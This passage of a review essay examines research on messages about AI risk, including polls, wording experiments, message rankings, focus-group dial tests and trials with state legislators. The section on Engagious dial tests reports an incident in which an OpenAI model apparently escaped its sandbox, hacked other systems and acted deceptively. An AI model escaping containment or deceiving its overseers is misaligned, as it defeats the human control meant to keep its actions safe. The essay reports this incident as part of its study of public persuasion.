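A defender of the distraction hypothesis can reply that individual attitudes are the wrong thing to measure. A participant can rate two problems as serious without giving up anything, but a newspaper has one front page, a funder has a fixed budget, and a legislative committee can hold only so many hearings. Extinction could crowd out present harms in all three even if every voter remained equally worried about both. Ratings do not capture this competition, although the forced-choice tests that some campaigners use come a little closer.

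To test the institutional version, researchers would have to track what newsrooms, funders and legislatures did after a burst of news coverage of extinction risk from AI, and estimate what they would have done without it. This is much harder than showing people five headlines, because researchers can't randomly assign what a country's news covers.

### Eleven arguments for the same danger

An informal poll in 2024 compared reasons to believe that AI may end humanity. It surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, the largest with 500 people. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again.

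The poll was small and its analysis casual, so its results are better treated as hints. In the largest round, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. With 500 people, about 100 raised their estimate and 75 lowered it. If each change were equally likely to be up or down, a split at least this uneven would happen about 7% of the time.

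One of the eleven arguments was a control. The survey introduced it, like the others, as a reason to think that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling argument, but it ranked third from last at raising their estimates of the danger.

This is understandable, because the music argument was plausible, and people asked whether a text is compelling may judge whether it is true without considering what it is meant to prove. So a campaigner who asks only which message people find most compelling could choose one that they accept but that doesn't change their view of the danger.

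The argument from expert opinion did worst of all, although campaigners use it constantly. This is probably because its text suggested that experts put the chance of catastrophe at around 5%, which was also the median in a survey of machine learning researchers cited by Hoes and Gilardi. Participants in the poll had started with an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%, so more than half of them would have learned that experts were less worried than they were. It was reasonable for them to lower their estimates.

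The 22-word statement of 2023 avoided this problem by giving no number, so readers could see that eminent people were worried but not how worried. A 5% chance of human extinction would be appalling in any other field, but it can reassure someone who had feared a higher one.

The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, for example through catastrophic tools or change that comes too fast. Arguments about AI as a rival agent or a second species ranked lower. This fits the idea that people more readily accept familiar dangers. However, with only about 45 people per argument, the ranking could easily change if the poll were repeated. The arguments also differed in much more than familiarity.

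Counterarguments seemed to matter more than the choice of argument. In the first round, each argument was followed by a list of objections, and 21 participants lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. In later rounds, which left out the objections, estimates rose slightly on average. This compares separate rounds rather than randomly assigned groups, and the first round was very small, but it suggests that a warning that persuades people on its own may do badly in a debate.

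The answer format also affected the results. Participants who chose from buttons, which included options for less than 1% and for 1 to 5%, gave lower initial estimates than those who typed a number or moved a slider. Poll figures on the public's fear of extinction may therefore partly reflect the answer options offered. Some answers were also hard to interpret. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

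### Human-like wording against content

A simple story needs a clear actor, and writers often make the AI system that actor by describing it as if it were a person. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews a theory that such descriptions spread because they are easy to remember and pass on. These descriptions let people explain a machine through beliefs and desires, which everyone already understands. Critics worry that they also make people overestimate what AI can do.

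Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether human-like wording changes views of AI. They took neutral published articles about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and about recommendation systems, which choose what people see on sites like Netflix. They edited each article into two versions with the same content. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

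Participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages, took a comprehension test and answered more questions. A separate group read articles about catastrophic risks instead, to check whether one reading session could change views at all. Hou and colleagues excluded people who failed the comprehension test, which left 815 participants, 97 of them in the catastrophe group.

They measured the evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

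$$BF_{10} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{there is an effect})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{there is no effect})}$$

A value of 10 means that the data are ten times as likely if there is an effect as if there is none. $BF_{01}$ is the inverse, so a large value favours no effect. These ratios are useful here because an ordinary significance test cannot distinguish good evidence that wording makes no difference from a lack of evidence either way.

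Human-like wording made little or no difference. Across both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including who is responsible for harm, whether AI will replace workers and whether humans will lose control of it. The evidence was inconclusive on the remaining outcome, whether AI will match human teachers. The results were less clear for language models alone. The evidence favoured no effect on seven outcomes, weakly supported an effect on one and was inconclusive on five.

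The catastrophe articles had stronger effects on some views. Participants saw AI's impact on society less positively afterwards, with a Bayes factor of 147,324, and had less confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of 36.87. These numbers measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change. A standard approximation makes it possible to estimate the size:

$$BF_{01} \approx \sqrt{n}\left(1+\frac{t^2}{n-1}\right)^{-n/2}$$

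Here $n$ is the number of people and $t$ is the average change divided by its standard error. With $n = 97$, the two results imply average changes of about 0.6 and 0.35 standard deviations of the individual changes. These figures are rough because Hou and colleagues may have made different assumptions about which effects were plausible beforehand.

The evidence favoured little or no change, after reading the articles, in beliefs about whether AI will replace human workers ($BF_{01} = 7.01$) and about how much responsibility users and developers bear for harm (4.83 and 3.27). More surprisingly, it was inconclusive on whether the articles changed beliefs about the risk of humans losing control of AI. A frightening text can evidently darken people's view of AI in general without clearly changing their belief in the specific claim that advanced systems could escape control.

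The result on safety testing is also less secure than its Bayes factor suggests. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in a fixed order, so the later questions may have drawn less confident answers regardless of the reading. The result on AI's impact on society is firmer because the question was the same both times. But the analysis compares the catastrophe group only with its own earlier answers, and some participants may have guessed what the researchers expected.

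The experiment supports the view that what a text says about AI matters more than whether it describes AI as thinking. It does not show that wording in general is unimportant, because human-like wording is not necessarily easier to read. It also measured views immediately after one reading. If human-like stories spread because people remember and repeat them, that advantage would appear later, and the experiment would not have detected it.

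Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, found that wording mattered more. In their first experiment, 862 people in Germany read a news article about a study in which an AI chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. The article emphasised either the progress this represented or its risks. It also described the chatbot in human-like terms such as warmth and empathy, in machine-like terms such as precision and objectivity, or in neither way.

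A factorial experiment combines every version of one feature with every version of another, so it can show whether the effect of one depends on the other. The table gives average trust in the AI on a seven-point scale, relative to the article that emphasised risk and used neither kind of description. The figures combine the estimated effects for a reader with average experience of AI.

| | Neither description | Machine-like | Human-like |
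|---|---|---|---|
| Risk article | 0 | +0.48 | +0.28 |
| Progress article | +0.43 | +0.43 | +0.31 |

Describing the chatbot as precise and objective raised trust by about half a point when the article emphasised risk, but not when it emphasised progress. Silva Luna and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest the description reassured readers who had just read about dangers and was redundant for those who had read about progress. The human-like description had a weaker effect, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

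This result need not contradict Hou's, because the two experiments used "wording" in different senses. Hou and colleagues tried to keep the content of their articles the same. Here the wording changed the content, because calling a chatbot precise and objective tells readers something favourable about it. The outcomes also differed, since trusting a chatbot's medical answers is not the same as believing that AI is safe.

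In the second experiment, 868 people read about AI's progress or its risks and then talked to a chatbot about another subject. This time the article had no reliable direct effect on trust in the chatbot, although the progress version slightly increased trust indirectly by reducing fear. What people read about AI may matter less once they have used a system themselves, though the article and the conversation were about different topics.

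### Making a distant danger feel close

Many AI stories are about events that nobody has experienced, and campaigners often try to make such events more personal. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, tested a way of doing this on two risks unrelated to AI. Their system asks for details about a person's life and uses them to start a story in which the danger has arrived. The person then continues the story, and a language model suggests short additions to accept or ignore.

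One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to American science funding. In its story, the participant waited 14 months to see a medical specialist because there was too little money to train doctors. The other experiment, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. In each experiment, some participants co-wrote the personal story, some read an expert-written story on the same topic, and some used the system to write about an unrelated topic, such as meeting a celebrity.

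Co-writing made the dangers feel closer than the expert-written stories did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. The effects on policy attitudes differed much more, so feeling close to a danger does not reliably make people want to do more about it. Compared with the expert-written story, co-writing raised support for science funding by 0.16 standard deviations and for satellite security by 0.54. Compared with irrelevant writing, it raised support for science funding by only 0.10, which was not statistically significant.

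Ashkinaze and colleagues think that people had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage over the previous two years. In the science experiment, compared with the expert story, the personal story had a moderate effect (0.32 standard deviations) on the attitudes of people who knew little about the topic and almost no effect on everyone else's. If AI risk follows the same pattern, a new story will most influence people who have heard little about the subject. Familiarity with a topic may make people harder to persuade. This is distinct from the illusory truth effect, which concerns familiarity with a particular claim.

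The extra detail also had drawbacks. Some participants thought that a 14-month wait was unrealistic, and one complained that the satellite story was "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others became so absorbed in their own predicament that they overlooked the policy. A vivid account of one family ruined by AI might likewise seem personal and urgent without making clear what a legislator should do. It may also be easier to attack than a general warning, because it gives doubters a specific detail to reject.

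### From opinion to signature

Most of these experiments asked only what people thought, but Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, also gave participants something real to do. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Few understood much about the technology. Only 24% of the control group picked the correct account of how chatbots work from three options, less than the one third expected from guessing.

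Participants read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or none. The optimistic statement said AI and automation would raise productivity and create jobs, and promised policies to promote them. The pessimistic one said AI and automation would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one said the future was uncertain, described both possibilities and made both promises.

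In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Warnings of danger shifted opinion more than reassurance did, as in the earlier experiments on beliefs about AI's effects. This experiment also used only one statement of each kind.

The statements mostly weakened people's existing views. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who were initially pessimistic, and the pessimistic statement increased concern about jobs mainly among those who were initially optimistic. This differs from the experiments in which easy wording mainly strengthened existing opinions. Many people may not yet think their political side has a fixed position on AI.

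Participants could then support one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements. In the control group, 45% said they would sign one. The optimistic statement lowered this share by 3.0 percentage points and the balanced one by 3.5, while the pessimistic one had no reliable effect. A story about job losses could therefore persuade more people that politicians should act without making them more willing to act themselves.

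About 43% of the whole sample said they intended to sign the petition, but only about 3% did. The link came at the end of the survey, when many participants probably just wanted to finish.

The petition people chose also depended on whether they had to sign it. In the control group, 17% said they would sign the pessimistic petition, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one. The balanced petition, whose message had the least simple structure, received 52% of the real signatures from the whole sample, compared with 36% for the pessimistic one and 12% for the optimistic one. Signatures on the site were public, so people may have preferred a position that nobody could call extreme. But Battiston and colleagues could not link the signatures to the statements people had read, so nobody knows whether any of the stories led people to sign.

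The effects on opinion did not last. About two months later, 2,991 of the participants answered a second survey, and policy preferences did not differ between those who had read different statements. The smaller sample could have missed a weak effect, and an American election and the fall of the German government took place between the two surveys. Still, a story people hear once seems to have little influence on their politics by the time they can act on it.

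### Separating ease and repetition from content

None of these experiments shows whether being easy to read or familiar helps a story about AI win people over. Hoes and Gilardi kept the style of their headlines constant and changed the content. Brodeur and colleagues changed both the content and the messenger. Hou and colleagues came closest to changing only the wording, but they changed how human the AI sounded rather than how easy the text was to read. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured how familiar people already were with the topic but did not experimentally vary that familiarity. None of them randomly varied how often people saw the same story.

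A factorial experiment could vary both wording and repetition. Researchers would write an easy and a hard version of the same claim, and randomly assign people to read one version either once or several times. For the extinction story, the easy version might be "People could lose control of very advanced AI, and it could kill everyone," and the hard version might be "Humanity could forfeit its capacity to govern highly advanced artificial intelligence, with universal mortality as a potential consequence." A reassurance story would also need an easy and a hard version, such as "People will be able to keep very advanced AI under control" and "Humanity will retain the capacity to govern highly advanced artificial intelligence."

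In the extinction example, "It could kill everyone" is easier to read than "universal mortality", but it is also more frightening. Before the experiment, a separate group would have to rate many pairs of sentences for ease, emotional force and meaning, so that the researchers could keep the pairs that differed only in ease. They would also need several pairs for each story. Otherwise the result might depend on a particular phrase, as the research on hard-to-pronounce names seems to have depended on particular names.

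For each story, the results would follow this equation:

$$\text{belief} = \mu + \alpha E + \beta R + \gamma ER + \text{error}$$

$E$ is 1 for people who read the easy version and 0 for the others, and $R$ is 1 for people who read it several times. The average belief of people who read the hard version once is $\mu$. Easy wording adds $\alpha$ to this average for people who read the claim once, and repetition adds $\beta$ for people who read the hard version. $\gamma$ is how much more repetition adds for the easy version than for the hard one, and is negative if it adds less.

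The theories described earlier suggest different values for $\gamma$. If a claim seems true because it is easy to process, repetition has more room to make the hard version easier, so $\gamma$ should probably be negative. If a claim seems true because it links ideas readers already have, they may need to understand it before repetition can help, so the easy version could gain more. Neither theory requires these results, but a clear result would favour one over the other.

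Six readings over two weeks would be enough for the repeated condition, because most of the gain in the trivia experiments came from the first few. People assigned to a single reading would read unrelated texts the other times, so that everyone did the same amount of work. At each reading, participants should rate how interesting the text is, not whether it is true, because judging its truth can remove the effect of repetition. The final questions should come at least a week after the last reading, because a campaign would need the effect to last that long.

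Such an experiment would need many people. Suppose that repetition has an average effect of 0.17 standard deviations, the pooled estimate for news headlines. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the researchers would need

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8}{0.17}\right)^2 \approx 271$$

people in each of the four groups, or about 1,085 in total, for each story. Detecting a value of $\gamma$ equally large would take four times as many, about 4,340, because it is a difference between two differences. That is fewer than half the number Battiston and colleagues surveyed.

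The final questions could cover belief, worry and support for particular policies. The researchers could also ask people to divide a fixed budget between extinction and present harms, since rating scales let people avoid choosing between them. Giving each group a separate petition link would show how many actual signatures each version produced. But only about 3% of people may sign, so even a sample of several thousand would detect only a large difference between groups.

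Structural simplicity would be harder to test, because a text that gives three causes makes a different claim from a text that gives one. Researchers could keep the conclusion the same, describe every cause in equally easy words, and add detail about the single cause so that both texts were the same length. People might still prefer one version because they found its causes more plausible, so researchers would also have to vary which cause appeared alone.

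## Message rankings, focus groups and before-and-after polls

Campaigners on a short deadline can rarely wait for an experiment with several thousand participants, so they are more likely to ask people which message they prefer, watch a small group react to a script, or poll an audience before and after a talk. People have tried all of these methods on AI risk, and the results seem to conflict. Messages about extinction came last in one ranking, but in other tests people took the danger more seriously after hearing about it. Much of the conflict arises because the tests measure different things.

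### Choosing the best and worst of four

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages on AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. They wanted to learn which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

They used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, in which participants see a few items at a time and pick the best and the worst. People who rate messages one at a time often give nearly all of them high marks, which MaxDiff prevents by making them choose. Market researchers often use it. NYU Stern (2025), for example, used it to compare 30 to 35 marketing messages for each of seven brands.

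Each participant answered 15 questions, and each question showed four of the 18 messages at random. On average, a participant therefore saw each message

$$\frac{15\times4}{18}\approx 3.3$$

times. Across the whole sample, each message appeared about 3,500 times. A simple way to score a message is

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{times chosen as best}-\text{times chosen as worst}}{\text{times shown}}$$

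which gives 1 to a message that always wins, −1 to one that always loses, and 0 to one that people pick as best and worst equally often.

Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second. Messages about weapons did moderately well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about extinction came last. Mental health scored low largely because of one message, in which the speaker found AI "a good therapist" until it made them doubt what was real. Without it, the theme would have averaged zero. One message can lower a theme's average this much, and the extinction result comes from only three, a small sample of what a campaigner might say on the subject. The three messages about children all scored about the same, so that result probably depends less on wording.

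Trippenbach and colleagues call extinction the lowest-performing theme across all demographics, but in their detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Among the other themes, the weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants, and people aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality.

The researchers kept the messages similar in length, so they compared simple stories with each other rather than with complicated ones. A message's subject mattered more than its technique, such as telling a personal story or appealing to consensus. This is some evidence that short messages about AI win because of their subject. But familiarity may also explain the result, because people hear about unemployment far more often than about human extinction, and the researchers did not measure how familiar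 each message felt.

In focus groups, people cared about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This fits the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, in which a pessimistic statement about jobs made people want politicians to act but did not make them more willing to sign a petition.

The Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations produced the study. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Seismic as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. The paper's acknowledgements name no funder. Its authors take extinction risk seriously and hope that laws prompted by nearer harms will reduce it too, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to fail. But they were also arguing for a change of strategy, which this result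 supports.

### Three explanations that the ranking did not test

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings about extinction don't mobilise people. The first is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defensive, so they cling to their existing worldview and dismiss the message. The paper gives the slogan "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" as an example of a message that might catch people's attention but then be dismissed for this reason.

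Another reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every four months grows 512-fold in three years, but someone who expects it to keep adding the same amount every four months would predict only tenfold growth. A person who makes this mistake about AI will find warnings of rapid change far-fetched.

The last is the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. Most parents can relate to losing a child more easily than to an AI takeover, which nobody has lived through.

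Research on other subjects supports all three effects, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of them for AI, and the ranking doesn't provide any. To test the first explanation, for instance, researchers would need pairs of messages that differ only in whether they mention death. The extinction messages differed from the jobs messages in many other ways, including how likely people thought the danger was. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research in which the public considered catastrophic risks from AI unlikely, so people may have ranked extinction last simply because they didn't expect it to happen, rather than because of a bias.

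The ranking of the themes also fits poorly with the idea that people avoid messages about death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about inequality. The children's theme did very well, although it led people in focus groups to bring up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides were covered in news stories about chatbots.

Trippenbach and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty, which is that the 1983 television film *The Day After* changed opinion about nuclear weapons by depicting a nuclear war. They reply that many viewers remembered the Second World War and could relate the film to their own lives. That fits the explanation based on self-reference, but it makes the one based on death harder to believe, because viewers who remembered bombed cities would have had the strongest reminders of death.

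### A break-in that sounded like science fiction

In a dial test, people continuously record their reactions as they listen to a script, usually with a dial or slider, so researchers can see which sentences they responded to well or badly. *UK Compass*, a British report on voters and AI, describes a dial test of five policy messages. The strongest named who was responsible, the choice they were making, what was at stake and what should be done. Five messages provide only weak evidence, but the result suggests that a story benefits from a clear actor, which the 22-word statement of 2023 lacks.

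Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of dial tests, held in late July and mid-August 2026 with focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The script began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved to catastrophic risks, and ended with proposals for regulation.

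In the first round, the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a very recent event.

The event was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Engagious, an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and acted deceptively. The full extent of the incident became known between the two rounds.

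The new script described the incident in what Engagious calls an "easy-to-understand narrative". Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect", with people who might have dismissed the catastrophic risks as scaremongering now finding them plausible.

Participants also began to mention films and television, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The new script acknowledged that AI risk sounds like "science fiction" and "Hollywood", which may have prompted these comparisons. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such films make an AI takeover seem like fantasy. In these groups, a real event may instead have made the films seem more realistic.

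The account was simple, but it was also evidence that AI systems don't always stay where their makers put them, and anyone who had assumed otherwise had good reason to reconsider. Familiarity with the incident can't explain the effect either, since most of the group hadn't heard of it. But the script also warned that people could use AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, and the break-in is little evidence of those dangers. Nor does it show whether such a system could ever disempower humanity. If participants became more worried about all of these dangers, the story changed their views more than its evidence justified.

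The comparison between the rounds is weak evidence of what caused the change. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and does not report the number of participants or their dial scores. It also changed other parts of the script, for example by replacing the claim that AI makes people "dumber", which users did not believe about themselves, with the more successful claim that AI is "dehumanizing". People in a focus group can also hear one another, so one horrified participant may affect the rest.

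In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included a "kill switch" for turning off AI in a crisis and a duty to report incidents. Conservatives liked specific measures better than "more regulation". A campaign for these policies might therefore not need to convince everyone of the extinction story.

Engagious also tested an optimistic script, which did poorly. Participants did not believe its claims that AI would hugely improve health, food production and the economy, or that it would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. This story is as simple as any warning, so simplicity was not enough to make it convincing.

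This is not a fair measure of how well reassurance works in general. Engagious, which does not name its client, was looking for a message in favour of safety rules and revised its script for that message to improve it. A company promoting AI would probably have written a more modest optimistic script. Engagious does not report testing the claim that the danger is hype. The race with China came up mainly as a worry among conservatives. Some conservative men feared that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself, though most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

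A message can also do well in a test without being true. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticises a Blue Rose Research survey that measured how far a political advertisement moved voters towards Democratic candidates. The advertisement claimed that AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, but ITIF found no credible basis for that figure. ITIF has its own view of AI and dismisses the survey's question about superintelligence as science fiction, but its point about the advertisement is sound. Even an invented figure would score well in this test if it won votes.

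### An evening at Harvard

Trippenbach and colleagues expected people to dismiss the slogan "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". The slogan is also the title of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which Soares spoke about at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's views changed.

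Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys.

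Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended strongly on how much people said they had already heard about the subject. The table omits one person who had heard nothing.

| Earlier exposure | People | Moved up | Did not move | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
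| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

Percentages can be misleading in groups this small. Nine of the people who had heard a little moved up, by an average of about 20 points, or one step on the scale of seven ranges. The fall among the ten self-described experts came from two people who each moved down about one step. This is too little to show that the event made experts less worried, although none of them became more worried.

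Kestin and Soares give a likelihood ratio of 512 to 1 for the change among the people who had heard a little. It compares how well two hypotheses predict that all nine people who moved would move up. If up and down were equally likely, the chance would be $(1/2)^9$, or 1 in 512. The other hypothesis is that anyone who moves is certain to move up, which predicts the result perfectly because Kestin and Soares chose it to fit the result. A fairer alternative would treat every probability of moving up, from 0 to 1, as equally plausible beforehand:

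$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^9\,dp}{(1/2)^9}=\frac{1/10}{1/512}\approx 51$$

This is still strong evidence that the answers moved upwards, but it says nothing about why.

The surveys had no control group, so nobody knows how the answers would have changed after an hour on another subject, or after a talk by someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated. People who have just heard an author argue his case may feel pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. The 40 people who answered only the first survey may have included some who left unconvinced. Kestin and Soares asked about earlier exposure only after the event, when someone whose view had just changed might have decided that they had known very little before.

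The audience was also unusual. People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title are unlikely to be put off by the title. Even before the talk, their median estimate was around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, although the researchers were not asked to assume that companies would go largely unimpeded. We therefore can't tell from this event whether the slogan repels the general public.

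Soares also had an interest in the result. He was the speaker, co-wrote both the book and the survey report, and was president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about the dangers of advanced AI. Kestin, the report's other author, was the moderator. They disclose this and most of the limitations above, but an independent researcher would have been a better choice to run the survey.

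The people who had heard only a little also became more confident in their estimates, by an average of 0.80 on a five-point scale. This may have been reasonable after an hour on a subject that was new to them. But research on the easiness effect found that clear explanations made lay readers surer of their own judgement, so their added confidence does not show that their new estimates were more accurate.

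The event is poor evidence for the power of simple stories in any case. Its title was short, but the audience heard an hour of argument and questions. Kestin also raised objections, such as that models trained on human writing might understand human goals better. In the informal poll of 2024 described earlier, arguments followed by objections mostly lowered people's estimates, but at Harvard Soares was there to answer the objections.

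### Asking people whether they changed their minds

A cheaper method is to ask people afterwards whether a message changed their views. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, tried this in a pilot study with 100 Americans. Twenty were friends and family, and he recruited the other 80 through Prolific for $125.71. Each person read one of four short texts: a summary of experts' concerns, an explanation of how AI systems pursue goals too literally, an analogy about superintelligence, or a story about gradually losing control of AI. They then said how the text had affected their concern about catastrophic risks and their support for regulation.

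After about three minutes of reading, 79% said they were more concerned. In the informal poll of 2024, only 20% raised their estimate of the danger after reading a short argument. The questions differ, because someone can worry more about a danger without thinking it more likely. But asking people whether a text affected them encourages them to say yes, especially if the person asking is a friend who cares about the answer. They also may not remember exactly how worried they were before reading.

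The four texts did not differ reliably from one another. Wilson describes the effect on concern as moderate, based on a statistic called Cohen's $f$. With four groups and 100 people, it is

$$f=\sqrt{\frac{3F}{96}}$$

where $F$ compares the differences between the groups with the differences within them. His result of $F=1.67$ gives $f=0.228$. But this measures how much the texts differed in effect, not how much they changed anyone's mind. If all four worked equally well, $F$ would still average about 1 because of chance, and $f$ would be about 0.18. For support for regulation, Wilson found 0.176.

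The story of gradual loss of control had the highest average on both questions, and the explanation of literal goals had the lowest average on concern. With 25 people per text, this order could easily be due to chance, so it is at most weak evidence that stories work better than abstract explanations.

### How the last-placed message can still persuade

The Harvard event and Wilson's pilot are weak evidence that warnings about extinction change minds. Hoes and Gilardi's randomised headline experiments are much better evidence that they can. These results don't contradict the MaxDiff ranking, because a ranking only compares messages with one another.

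Every MaxDiff question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores add up to zero if each message appears equally often. Some messages will therefore score below zero even if all 18 would persuade people, and some will score above zero even if none would. A message that scores zero did about as well as the others and may still persuade people.

People may also find a message compelling because they already believe it. Suppose a woman is 90% sure that AI will destroy many jobs and thinks there is a 5% chance that it will end humanity. A message about jobs makes her 91% sure of the job losses, and a message about extinction raises her estimate of that risk to 10%. If someone asks her which message is more compelling, she may well choose the one about jobs, although the other changed her mind more. The argument about music in the 2024 poll likewise seemed compelling but changed few minds.

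A MaxDiff ranking is still useful to a campaigner who wants to open with a message most people will accept. It is less useful for predicting whether people will act, because they are poor judges of what they will do. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, most people who said they would sign a petition never did.

Trippenbach and colleagues could have tested the effect on beliefs with a sample not much larger than the one they had. Suppose they had randomly assigned people to read messages on one of the six themes or to read nothing. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.28 standard deviations for any one theme, they would have needed

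$$2\left(\frac{2.8}{0.28}\right)^2=200$$

people in each of the seven groups, or 1,400 altogether. That is about a third more than they surveyed, although reliably telling the themes apart would take more people still.

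## Evidence from legislators

A campaign for an AI law has to convince legislators, and a message that works on voters may not work on them. Legislators hear from advocates all the time, which could make them harder to persuade. But they also have to take positions on many subjects they know little about, which could make them rely on the first story they hear. Political scientists have run randomised trials with US state legislators, including one that used stories about AI.

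### Stories by email

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested whether stories get legislators' attention. In late 2021, working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, offering information about AI and a place at a webinar in December. They randomly sent each office one of six emails.

The six emails combined three types of content with two frames, one about technological and economic competition and the other about AI's ethical and social effects. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. According to Schiff and Schiff, the stories included growing competition between the United States and China, and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. The first is a version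 of the race with China, and the second is a present-harm story.

Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by clicks on the story or fact sheet, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Compared with the control emails, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information raised it by 28%, and they concluded that the two worked equally well. Emails about ethics also did as well as emails about competition among legislators of both parties.

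These are relative increases, which can sound larger than they are. If 5% of the control group engaged, for example, the figures would be 6.4% for expert information and 6.7% for stories, so a story would lead fewer than two extra offices in every hundred to engage. If about 2,430 offices received each type of content, the gap of 0.3 percentage points between stories and expert information would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points. Either could be somewhat better without the trial detecting it.

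A campaign that had sent only the stories might have credited them with every click. But offices also responded to the control emails. If engagement was 34% higher with a story, the share of it that the story itself produced was only

$$\frac{0.34}{1.34}\approx 25\%$$

The other three quarters would have come from an email with no story in it. The same caution applies when an advocacy group counts the offices it has briefed or the politicians who have endorsed its message. Those counts measure the group's activity, and to measure its influence, the group would need to compare these offices with similar ones it had not contacted.

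The extra engagement shows only attention. A staff member may have clicked, perhaps to see what the other side was saying, and nobody asked the legislators what they believed afterwards. When Schiff and Schiff described the trial for a general audience, they said the stories were as "persuasive" as expert information, which their measurements can't establish.

The trial compared storytelling with expertise, not simple messages with complicated ones. A fact sheet can be short and plain, and a story about rivalry between two countries can involve many causes. The researchers varied the emails' strategy and frame, so the results do not show whether a shorter email would have done better.

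The trial took place almost a year before ChatGPT came out, when AI was new to most state legislators. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy engaged more, so the same emails might attract less interest now that AI bills are common. Offices in well-resourced legislatures also engaged more. Schiff and Schiff point out that this is a problem, since the legislatures with the fewest sources of information probably need information most.

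Personal stories have attracted attention on other subjects too. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) describes Penn State research in which policymakers were more likely to engage with emails about substance use when the sender wrote about their own experience of it. A parent whose child has been harmed by a chatbot could write such an email, but nobody can write from experience about human extinction. COMPASS's *Which state policymakers are reading your science communication emails, really?* reports that female, white and more junior legislators engage more quickly and consistently than others.

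### Stories that lose support

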